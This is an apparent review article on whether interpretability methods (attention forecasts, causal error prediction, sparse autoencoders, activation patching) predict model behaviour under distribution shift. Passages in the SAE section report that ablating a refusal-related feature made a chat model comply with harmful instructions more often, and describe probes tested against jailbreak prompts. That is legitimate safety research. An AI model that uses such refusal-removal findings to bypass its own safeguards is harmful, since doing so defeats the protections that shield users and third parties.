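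The OOD score fell, as expected, in networks with heads that detected violations in the OOD strings, but it generally rose in networks with sign-matching heads on those strings. Such networks were more likely than others to follow the nested rule, yet they followed it more closely once the pattern was removed. The researchers saw the same contrast when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern and, with smaller effects, when they flattened one head at a time.

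This result applies only to heads sorted by their behaviour on the OOD strings, whereas the forecasts use heads sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by the familiar strings, ablation tended to lower the OOD score for both types. One reason may be that heads can change type between the two sets of strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the OOD strings, where a sign-matching head would have favoured the other brackets. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it, but not that most of the heads used in the forecasts do so.

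Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even in networks whose OOD score changed a great deal. Across networks, the effects on familiar and OOD strings had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the damage on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An intervention that has little effect on familiar data may still change behavior on new data.

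Ablating the predictive heads in the question-forming networks raised the average OOD score by 0.2 percentage points with one method and lowered it by 0.7 with the other, and neither change was statistically significant. These heads predict the hierarchical rule to some extent, but the ablations give no evidence that they support or suppress it.

### Whether prediction is enough

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is a worthwhile goal for interpretability even if the explanation isn't faithful. They compare it to stating an instrument's tolerances, like those on the thermometer's data sheet. An internal pattern can reflect the rule a network has learned even if the network doesn't use that pattern to apply the rule. They note that geneticists often study correlations across populations because direct interventions can disrupt unrelated processes, and they see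 no reason to expect neural networks to be easier to take apart. Causal experiments also take a lot of resources, and their results often fit several explanations and may not hold on new data. For instance, the features that SAEs find depend heavily on the data used to find them.

The bracket experiment supports part of this argument. The attention heads predicted the rule better than chance, although no single account of their causal effects would cover them all. Lee and colleagues rate attention as failing all three of their standards for interpretability, including the ability to predict, but these forecasts are a counterexample on prediction, at least in networks this small. In language models, however, there is evidence that features with a confirmed causal role are the best predictors.

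The practical case is weaker, because the method depends on knowing the candidate rules. Li and colleagues looked for attention to violations because they already knew of the nested rule. Someone who knows both rules can also test the network directly on strings that separate them, just as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. The forecast would be most useful when nobody knows the possible rules or can produce the new inputs, but the experiments don't cover that situation. For example, the absence of hierarchical heads correctly implied that those 18 networks would not follow the nested rule, but it didn't show what they would do instead. The researchers discovered the first-symbol heuristic from the networks' answers to the OOD strings.

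Checking the forecasts also requires many comparable networks. Training the bracket networks and some of another type took about 25 hours on one powerful processor, which would not be possible for a population of large language models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that random variation and individual heads matter less as networks grow, so a similar analysis may be harder in larger ones.

The same mechanism can form in different places even in copies of one small language model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) trained copies of the language model Pythia-14M from different random starting weights, using the same text in the same order. The copies learned to handle ambiguous words at a similar pace, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. A method can still find these heads in each copy if it looks for them by what they attend to, as in the bracket study, rather than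 looking for a particular head in a particular layer.

A signal that predicts a network's behaviour without causing it can help a hospital or company decide against using a network or choose between two, but it is a poor guide to repair. The opposite effects of ablation in the bracket networks show that strengthening a pattern associated with the desired rule could make the behaviour worse.

### Tests on larger networks

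More recent studies have looked for similar signals in larger networks, mostly image classifiers. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) chose not to study mechanisms and instead looked for something like a medical biomarker, such as blood pressure. They treated a network's internal values for all the images in a class as a cloud of points. Among networks trained on ten classes of image, those with more compressed clouds generally did worse at recognising new classes, even when accuracy on the familiar ones was about the same. They tested this by freezing each network and training a simple classifier on its internal values for the new classes. The test therefore measures how reusable the network's features are, not how the network itself fails.

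Chou and colleagues then applied two measures of compression to publicly available networks, each of which came with an older and a newer set of weights. For 14 designs the measures favoured one set, and they tested both sets on nine new datasets. The favoured set did better in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73%). They report that choosing the set with the higher accuracy on familiar images was right only 37% of the time.

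The gap is smaller than it looks. The measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). Eight of the designs also belong to one family, so the comparisons are far from independent. For the largest network, the measures were right on only one of the nine datasets.

Which measure best predicts failure also depends on the kind of shift. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same but corrupted the images, for example by adding noise, accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor.

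Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, returned to mechanisms. They used 48 image classifiers and a dataset that shows seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each classifier trained on three of these styles and took its OOD test on the fourth. For every class, the researchers extracted a circuit, the small part of the network responsible for recognising it, and compared the circuits from different training styles. Their score is

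average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes.

A high score means that the network recognises a dog in much the same way in photographs and cartoons, and differently from the way it recognises a horse. The score's ranking of the 48 classifiers correlated at 0.88 with their ranking by OOD accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on the training styles and 0.58 for a common measure that compares internal values without using circuits. On two harder datasets, the circuit score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

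This result is stronger than any in the bracket study, but it may partly reflect how the classifiers were trained. They differed in design and training method, and those trained with one method had both the highest scores and the best OOD accuracy. In the bracket study's random splits, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention did. Banerjee and colleagues compare their score with more than 20 other predictors, but none uses only the training settings. They also fixed the random seeds, so the result doesn't show whether the score can distinguish networks that differ only in seed.

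The method also needs several kinds of training data. With only one training style, it cannot compare across styles, and the correlation dropped to about 0.4 to 0.5. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking approaches the true one as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes that better OOD accuracy always goes with a higher score. They support that assumption with experiments and prove it only for perfect accuracy.

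For large language models, the evidence so far is less encouraging. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on difficult mathematics problems. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved and must judge whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed in a specified way, such as having different numbers. In early trials with one model of about 8 billion weights, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's own uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

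In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the similar task of predicting how editing a language model's prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal values did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

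## Predicting which unfamiliar inputs a language model will get wrong

Someone using a language model needs to know whether its answer to an unfamiliar question is correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation of how a model solves familiar questions can help them tell. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with about 8 billion weights.

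Some researchers reason that a model that usually gets a kind of question right probably has a systematic method for it, and that they can find the internal variables the method uses. If those variables play their usual role in answering a new question, the answer is probably right. Otherwise, the model reached its answer some other way, and there is less reason to trust it.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

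| Task | What the model has to do | Shifts and their effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | Decide whether a price lies between two bounds | New currency symbol (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
| Name-tracking | Read a sentence that names two people and then repeats one, and give the other name | Chinese names (98% → 83%); reworded prompt (98% → 71%) |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Japanese labels (90% → 86%); different examples in the prompt (90% → 78%) |
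| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (65% → 60%); an extra option reading "The correct answer is A" (65% → 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books | Longer passages (97% → 96%); reworded prompt (97% → 92%) |

In the last task, the user asks which book a passage comes from, and an output counts as correct if it doesn't reveal the answer. Each shift changes something that shouldn't matter to the task. Huang and colleagues deliberately picked shifts that lowered accuracy.

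### The predictors

The simplest predictor is output confidence, the probability that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Huang and colleagues averaged this probability over either the first few tokens or only the tokens that state the answer. They also tried two values of temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

Another common method is to train a probe on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers. Researchers usually choose this token by convention, without checking what the model uses it for.

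Counterfactual simulation starts from a high-level causal model of the task and uses interchange interventions from causal abstraction. Researchers copy a causal variable from the new question into familiar questions that the language model answered correctly, then check whether those answers change as the causal model predicts. They don't need examples of wrong answers, but they have to run the language model once for each familiar question.

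Value probing avoids the extra runs. Researchers train a small classifier to read the variable's value, such as whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. On a new question, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. If the probability is split between two values, the score is low, which is a warning that the model may get the question wrong.

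### A price-range question worked through

Earlier research found that language models solve the price task with two checks. *P* is true if the price is above the lower bound, and *Q* is true if it is below the upper bound. The model answers yes only if both are true. In Llama, Huang and colleagues found both checks at the token for the whole-number part of the price, with *P* in layers 8 to 10 and *Q* in layers 11 and 12.

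Suppose the familiar questions are in dollars. A new one asks whether £7.50 is between £5 and £10, and the model answers yes. Counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

1. According to the account, a yes means that both *P* and *Q* were true.
2. To test *P*, take a dollar question where only *P* is false, such as whether $4 is between $6 and $9. The model correctly answered no.
3. Run the dollar question again with *P* copied from the pound question. Both checks should now be true, so the answer should change to yes.
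4. To test *Q*, do the same with a dollar question where only *Q* is false, such as whether $12 is between $6 and $9.
5. Repeat with other dollar questions. The score is the share of runs that give the predicted answer.

If 19 of 20 runs give the predicted answer, the score is 0.95 and the yes looks trustworthy. Suppose the model also answers yes to £12. If it correctly computed *Q* as false, copying *Q* won't change the dollar answers to yes, and the low score will flag the mistake. But if it wrongly computed *Q* as true, the copied value will produce a yes and the mistake will get a high score. Used this way, the method can detect answers that don't fit the variables, but not errors in the variables themselves.

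Huang and colleagues also allow a variable's expected value to come from the question instead of the model's answer. That would catch the remaining errors, but here it means already knowing the right answer, and a short program could then check the model's output directly.

### Results on familiar and shifted questions

On familiar questions, no predictor was best on every task. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on name-tracking (0.999) and cities (0.924). The last-token probe did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919). On MMLU, output confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785.

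Under shift, counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows seven of the settings. For confidence, the table gives the best of the four versions in each setting, which favors confidence because nobody could know in advance which version to use.

| Shift | Output confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
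|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The last-token probe had its worst result on name-tracking with a reworded prompt, where it fell from 0.822 to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence did best on the longer Harry Potter passages, a shift that hardly affected the model's accuracy.

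A further experiment with cities suggests that confidence scores predict errors less well when a shift lowers accuracy more. Huang and colleagues put two example cities from the same country in the prompt and varied the country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933, against 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With cities in Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the best confidence score's AUROC fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

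Counterfactual simulation differs from the last-token probe in where it reads and what it does there. To separate these effects, Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary correctness probes on the causal variables. These probes averaged 0.81 in the six shifted settings where those variables aren't at the last token, compared with 0.70 for the last-token probe, so the location helps by itself. But with the new currency, a probe on the causal variables scored only 0.693, well below the 0.856 for counterfactual simulation. Value probing was erratic, scoring 0.870 on prices with typos but 0.611 on Chinese names.

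### Limits of these tests

Huang and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This balance doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect the share of warnings that are correct. In a balanced set, a predictor that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would be correct in 80% of its warnings. On the longer Harry Potter passages, where the model is right 96% of the time, the same predictor would give about 3 correct warnings and 19 false ones per 100 outputs, so about 14% of its warnings would be correct.

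The method also needs an account of the mechanism beforehand, which Huang and colleagues took from earlier studies. For MMLU, they had only an account of how models pick an option by its position, which applies equally to law and algebra, and not of how models work out which option is right. That may be why the method had no advantage on the familiar MMLU questions, although it still helped on questions with the misleading option added.

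All the shifts leave the correct solution unchanged. If new conditions required a different solution, the model could carry out its usual mechanism perfectly and still be wrong, so a high score would be misleading. For example, a price-checking model might compare £7.50 with lower and upper bounds in dollars without converting the currency. Both checks would work as usual, and neither would reveal the mistake.

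### The same methods on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied counterfactual simulation and value probing to a more practical problem in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then judge with a single yes or no whether each program was correct. They tested the programs to see which judgements were right. The models were poor judges, with a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know which judgements to trust.

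The causal variable is the model's yes-or-no verdict. To find it, Campos and colleagues searched each of a few layers in each model for a six-dimensional subspace whose contents determine the answer when copied from the model's run on one program to its run on another. They fitted the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on different problems in the same language or another one. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right.

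| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Last-token probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen, performance dropped much less with the causal methods than with the ordinary probe when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method performed significantly better.

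Changing the kind of task lowered the scores more. Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors for Qwen on algorithmic contest problems and tested them on everyday tasks that use software libraries. All three trained methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49, while confidence scored 0.55. With the training and test tasks swapped, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence scored 0.67 without any labelled examples.

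On Qwen, the choice of subspace mattered, since value probing on random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the learned subspace produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases, but value probing there scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages, no better than with random subspaces. Control over the verdict didn't guarantee useful predictions, because a variable can determine the verdict equally well whether the verdict is right or wrong. Similarly, Huang and colleagues noticed that some early layers in Llama had a strong causal effect but predicted errors poorly.

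A predictor can also get a high AUROC by recognising difficult problems, even if it can't tell a right verdict from a wrong one on the same problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on the same problem, the trained predictors for Qwen scored about 0.62 in new languages. The researchers found the same pattern when predicting whether the program itself was correct. In familiar languages, a probe that read Qwen's internal values before it wrote any code scored 0.891, against 0.886 for a probe with access to the finished program. Such predictors can help decide which problems need extra checks, but they are much less useful for choosing between solutions to the same problem.

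### How much depends on looking inside

Reading a model's output probabilities, and not just its answer, can sometimes replace looking inside it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, that answered yes to every question in a balanced test and so was right half the time. Its preference for yes over no still varied with the evidence, but never enough to change the answer. Subtracting one constant from that preference raised accuracy to 81%, and the same constant worked on types of question that weren't used to choose it. A probe that is more accurate than the answers of such a model may only be correcting a bias that is visible in the output probabilities.

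How much internal probes improve on output-based methods depends on the type of question. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes scored 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while methods based on the output scored 0.44 to 0.64. The models gave the popular wrong answer confidently, so their confidence didn't help identify the errors. On three sets of ordinary questions, one model's own estimate of whether its answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as an internal method.

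Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for errors that a model makes despite having the right information. Their prompts pair eight nouns with eight action words, add 64 random tokens and then ask for the action word paired with one of the nouns. They trained probes to read the right word from a model's internal values. Across 14 models, the probes found the right word in about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, while picking one of the eight words at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

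One error predictor compares a probe's reading with the model's answer. When the probe is confident, the score is high if the two agree and low if they disagree. Across 16 models, this improved AUROC by 0.079 over output confidence, while the probe's confidence alone gave almost no improvement. The gain over predictive entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers, was only 0.025 and could be due to chance.

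Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text, or its amount. The probes' lead over output confidence averaged 0.100 and was positive for all six models under each change. When the researchers combined two changes, the lead was positive for five of the six. These results are encouraging, but the task is artificial and has one-word answers.

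Probes can work poorly on longer and more natural inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models had difficulty with very long texts and multi-turn conversations. Those probes don't predict mistakes, but probes that do read internal values in the same way, so they could have the same difficulty. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected that a model was working from corrupted input when its stated confidence did not reflect this, but reading that internal state successfully did not guarantee a good prediction of what the model would do.

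Sometimes it is enough to know that a shift in inputs has affected a model, without knowing which answers are wrong. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) measures how differently image classifiers process different classes. For one classifier, this separation fell from 0.365 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on drawings and other stylised pictures. *Inside-Out* (2026) proposes circuit-based measures for monitoring deployed image classifiers when new images are unlabelled. Such measures would need to be tested separately on language models.

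### Whether a predictor has to be causal

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behavior. Li and colleagues found attention heads that predicted which rule a network would follow on new data, even when ablating them gave no evidence that they supported the rule. These findings seem to conflict largely because the two groups asked different questions.

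Li and colleagues compared many networks. An attention head can be informative in that comparison because it tends to develop in the same training runs as the rule. Within a single network, the head is present for every input, so its presence can't identify which inputs the network will get wrong. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model, using variables whose values change with the input. Their method checks whether a known mechanism is still working. It wasn't designed to determine which of two rules a model has learned when both fit the familiar data.

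The results conflict on whether a signal must be causal to stay predictive under shift. The averages of 0.81 and 0.70 for probes in different locations favour causal variables. But on name-tracking with a reworded prompt, a probe on background variables, which play no part in the causal account, scored 0.749, while the same kind of probe on causal variables scored 0.665. In the experiments of Ravulapalli and colleagues, the probe is useful because it can read a right answer that the model failed to use. The last two results count against the rule that only causal signals are reliable, though causal variables still look like a good place to start.

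A fairer test would compare signals that predicted mistakes equally well before the shift. Researchers could train many copies of a language model on a task where each copy makes some mistakes on familiar inputs, unlike the bracket networks, which made almost none. In each copy, they would find two internal signals that predict these mistakes equally well, one that changes the answer when patched and one that doesn't. They would then freeze both predictors and test how well each predicts mistakes under several new shifts.

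If the causal signals kept more of their AUROC in most copies, that would support Huang and colleagues on predicting errors. The researchers could also use both kinds of signal to predict which rule each copy follows. If the non-causal signals predicted the rule as well as the causal ones but were worse at predicting individual errors, each side would be right about its own problem. Campos and colleagues came close to this comparison when they tried random subspaces, but they hadn't selected those subspaces to predict well on familiar programs, so the subspaces' failure in new languages doesn't show that a good non-causal predictor would fail too.

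## Tests of whether interpretations themselves hold on new data

Counterfactual simulation relies on an account of a model's mechanism that researchers worked out on familiar questions, and that account may not be true of new ones. Several groups have tested explanations that fit familiar inputs well on unfamiliar inputs, and found that they often fit worse.

### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network's internal values before trying to understand them. A common method, singular value decomposition, finds the directions along which the values vary most. Researchers keep only the first few directions and study the result, assuming it still behaves like the original.

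In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption by running the simplified versions as networks themselves. They trained small two-layer Transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. At each closing bracket, the network has to choose the type that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The first layer seems to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second seems to look for the most recent bracket at the current depth.

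The researchers collected the values that control the second layer's attention on 1,000 training strings and reduced them to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On structures that weren't in the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone relying on the simplified network would have wrongly expected the original to fail in those cases.

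A simplification can also err in the other direction and make the original model look more reliable than it is. In another simplification, the second layer gives all its attention to the single highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

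Friedman and colleagues suggest that the reduced values keep coarse distinctions, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the original needs on harder strings. For example, a version with eight dimensions did badly at some depths of 11 and 12 that the original handled well.

They found a similar gap in larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function, which requires finding one particular place in the text. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But they saw no clear gap on Java code with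 deeper nesting, so a change in the data doesn't always make a simplification less accurate. All these networks are small compared with current language models.

### Features that depend on the data and the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also simplify a network's internal values, and the features an SAE learns depend partly on its training text.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens, but one was trained on general web text and the other on chatbot conversations. They then looked for the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

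The chat SAE had a feature that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Ablating this feature's direction made the model comply with harmful instructions slightly more often than ablating the refusal direction did. The closest feature in the web-text SAE was less specific, and was often active on words such as "bomb" or "terrorists", whatever the user was asking for. It took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE did.

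This difference barely shows up in standard quality scores. On chat data, the chat SAE accounted for 81% of the variation in the model's internal values and the web-text SAE for 75%. Kissane and colleagues think that requests for harmful help are too rare in web text for an SAE with a limited number of features to learn one for them. They trained only one SAE on each dataset, and used only one small model, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to chance.

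Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that chance has a large effect on which features an SAE learns. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then matched each feature in one SAE with its closest partner in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two directions was at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

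Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Failing to find a dangerous concept in one dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. However, an older SAE design shared more features between runs, and earlier studies with smaller dictionaries had reported over 90% overlap.

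### SAE features compared with plain probes

Two groups found that probes reading a few SAE features coped worse with a shift in the data than ordinary probes, which can pick up any pattern in the model's internal values. If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, the SAE probes should have coped better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with plain probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using the model Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they also tested the probes on shifted data, for example with the text translated or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The SAE probes often did worse than the plain probes on this shifted data.

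In one task, an SAE feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. When they then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active on the French one.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the SAE probes were failing because they also used irrelevant features. They ranked eight features by relevance and removed all but the best. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The probes seem to fail mainly because even the relevant features don't work on the new inputs.

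At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2. Their shifted test set came from different sources than the training data and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in it. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A plain linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this set. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did almost perfectly on data similar to the training data but clearly worse on the shifted set.

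A plain probe trained on the SAE's approximation of the internal values scored lower than a probe trained on the original values, by 0.0018 AUROC on familiar test data and 0.048 on shifted data. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered much more for new prompts than for familiar ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the gap on shifted data only to 0.039.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that detect whether a question can be answered. Plain probes did better than the SAE features within each dataset, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

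### Where the dispute over SAEs stands

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, partly because of these results, but they still use SAEs as a tool. One reason is that the SAE exposed a flaw in their experiment. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones very well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before training any of the probes they compared. Without that correction, the plain probe might have relied on the question marks, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

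This supports a common defence of SAEs, that they are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, but an SAE doesn't. A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, makes the distinction in its title: *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Kantamneni and colleagues weaken the defence a little, because they found similar dataset flaws without SAEs by running a plain probe over millions of tokens of ordinary text and looking at what it responded to most. Smith and colleagues accept that this would probably have worked for them too, but say they might never have noticed the question marks with plain probes alone.

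Other defenders point to tasks where SAEs did better. Researchers at Anthropic reported that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, using probes that combined information from every token in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with SAE probes, the probes beat plain ones on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the plain probes also combined information across tokens.

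Better training might also help. Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE shows that a missing feature can appear when the data contain enough examples of it, and Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap to plain probes. But researchers must know in advance which domain will matter, and a shift is often a problem because nobody expected it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. The conference version gives 7% to 9% for three of the four designs tested, even though these SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore approximate internal values fairly well using mostly the wrong features, which makes it harder to treat its dictionary as a list of the model's own concepts.

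The remaining disagreement is largely about how useful an incomplete dictionary is. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating it as one practical way to divide up a network's internal values, which still allows using it for exploration. None of these results supports relying on an SAE feature under distribution shift without testing it on the shifted data.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

Activation patching is meant to show that a network uses a piece of information, not just that the information is present. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) argues that patching a chosen direction can succeed even when the network normally does the computation elsewhere.

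The paper illustrates this with a network that has three internal units, and numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose the network takes in a number *x* and outputs the same number:

- The first unit holds *x* but has no connection to the output.
- The second unit is always 0. If it ever had another value, twice that value would be added to the output.
- The third unit holds *x* and passes it to the output.

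Only the third unit contributes to the output. When *x* is 1, the units' values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When *x* is 5, the values are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first two units equally, copying it from the second run into the first. The average of the two units is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. If the researcher instead copies everything except that direction, the units become (3, −2, 5) and the output stays at 1. Together, these results make it appear that the direction carries *x* and nothing else matters, even though the direction doesn't include the third unit.

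The patch works because it moves information from a unit that can't affect the output into one that normally stays at 0. The second unit is a dormant pathway, meaning it can affect the output but does so only when someone intervenes.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and patch only the rest. In the example, this means copying the second unit alone. Its value is 0 in both runs, so the output doesn't change, which exposes the illusion. The other is to compare how much each part varies across ordinary inputs. In the example, the first unit varies with *x* and the second stays constant.

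The mistake matters on new data because anyone who monitors this direction is measuring the first unit. If new conditions changed the first unit without changing the third, the monitor would show a change in *x* that had no effect on the output. A change in the third unit alone would affect the output but would not appear on the monitor.

Researchers disagree about whether this happens in real language models. In one case, patching a single direction scored 46.7% on a measure of how far the model's answer moved, while patching the whole state that contained it scored −8%. Makelov and colleagues attribute this result to a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed that interpretation in a 2024 reply, as Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Finding an inert part in a direction doesn't settle the question, because the direction could still carry information that the network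 uses. Removing that part and measuring how much of the effect remains gives better evidence.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how patching part of a network's state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if the state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching everything. One part can exceed the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction. In the disputed case, the rest of the state would have to contribute about −55%.

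Patching a learned direction can change a model's answer more than replacing the whole input does. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that this excess comes mainly from how researchers find the direction. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended, but the usual training keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the answer has changed. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, and patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared in 14 models.

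Earlier in the network, the usual training produced directions that had a larger effect than patching the whole state at most locations. Some had an effect where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide this problem because it counts only whether the answer changed as predicted, not how far it moved. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. This comparison shows when a learned direction has a larger effect than the network's own state, but not whether a dormant pathway is responsible in a particular case.

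### Why explanations break down under shift

A method that looks for the most important patterns in a sample tends to miss rare ones. Suppose a feature is 1 on a share *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if the feature is present half the time and about 0.01 if it is present 1% of the time. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by variance, so it will probably discard the rare feature, even if the network relies on it completely whenever it appears. If the feature becomes common after deployment, the explanation omits something important. Friedman and colleagues add that how strongly a network represents a feature also depends on factors such as how hard the feature is to compute, which may have little to do with its importance.

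Some features don't appear in the sample. Friedman and colleagues compare this to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as test images. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so those images could not have revealed what these cells do.

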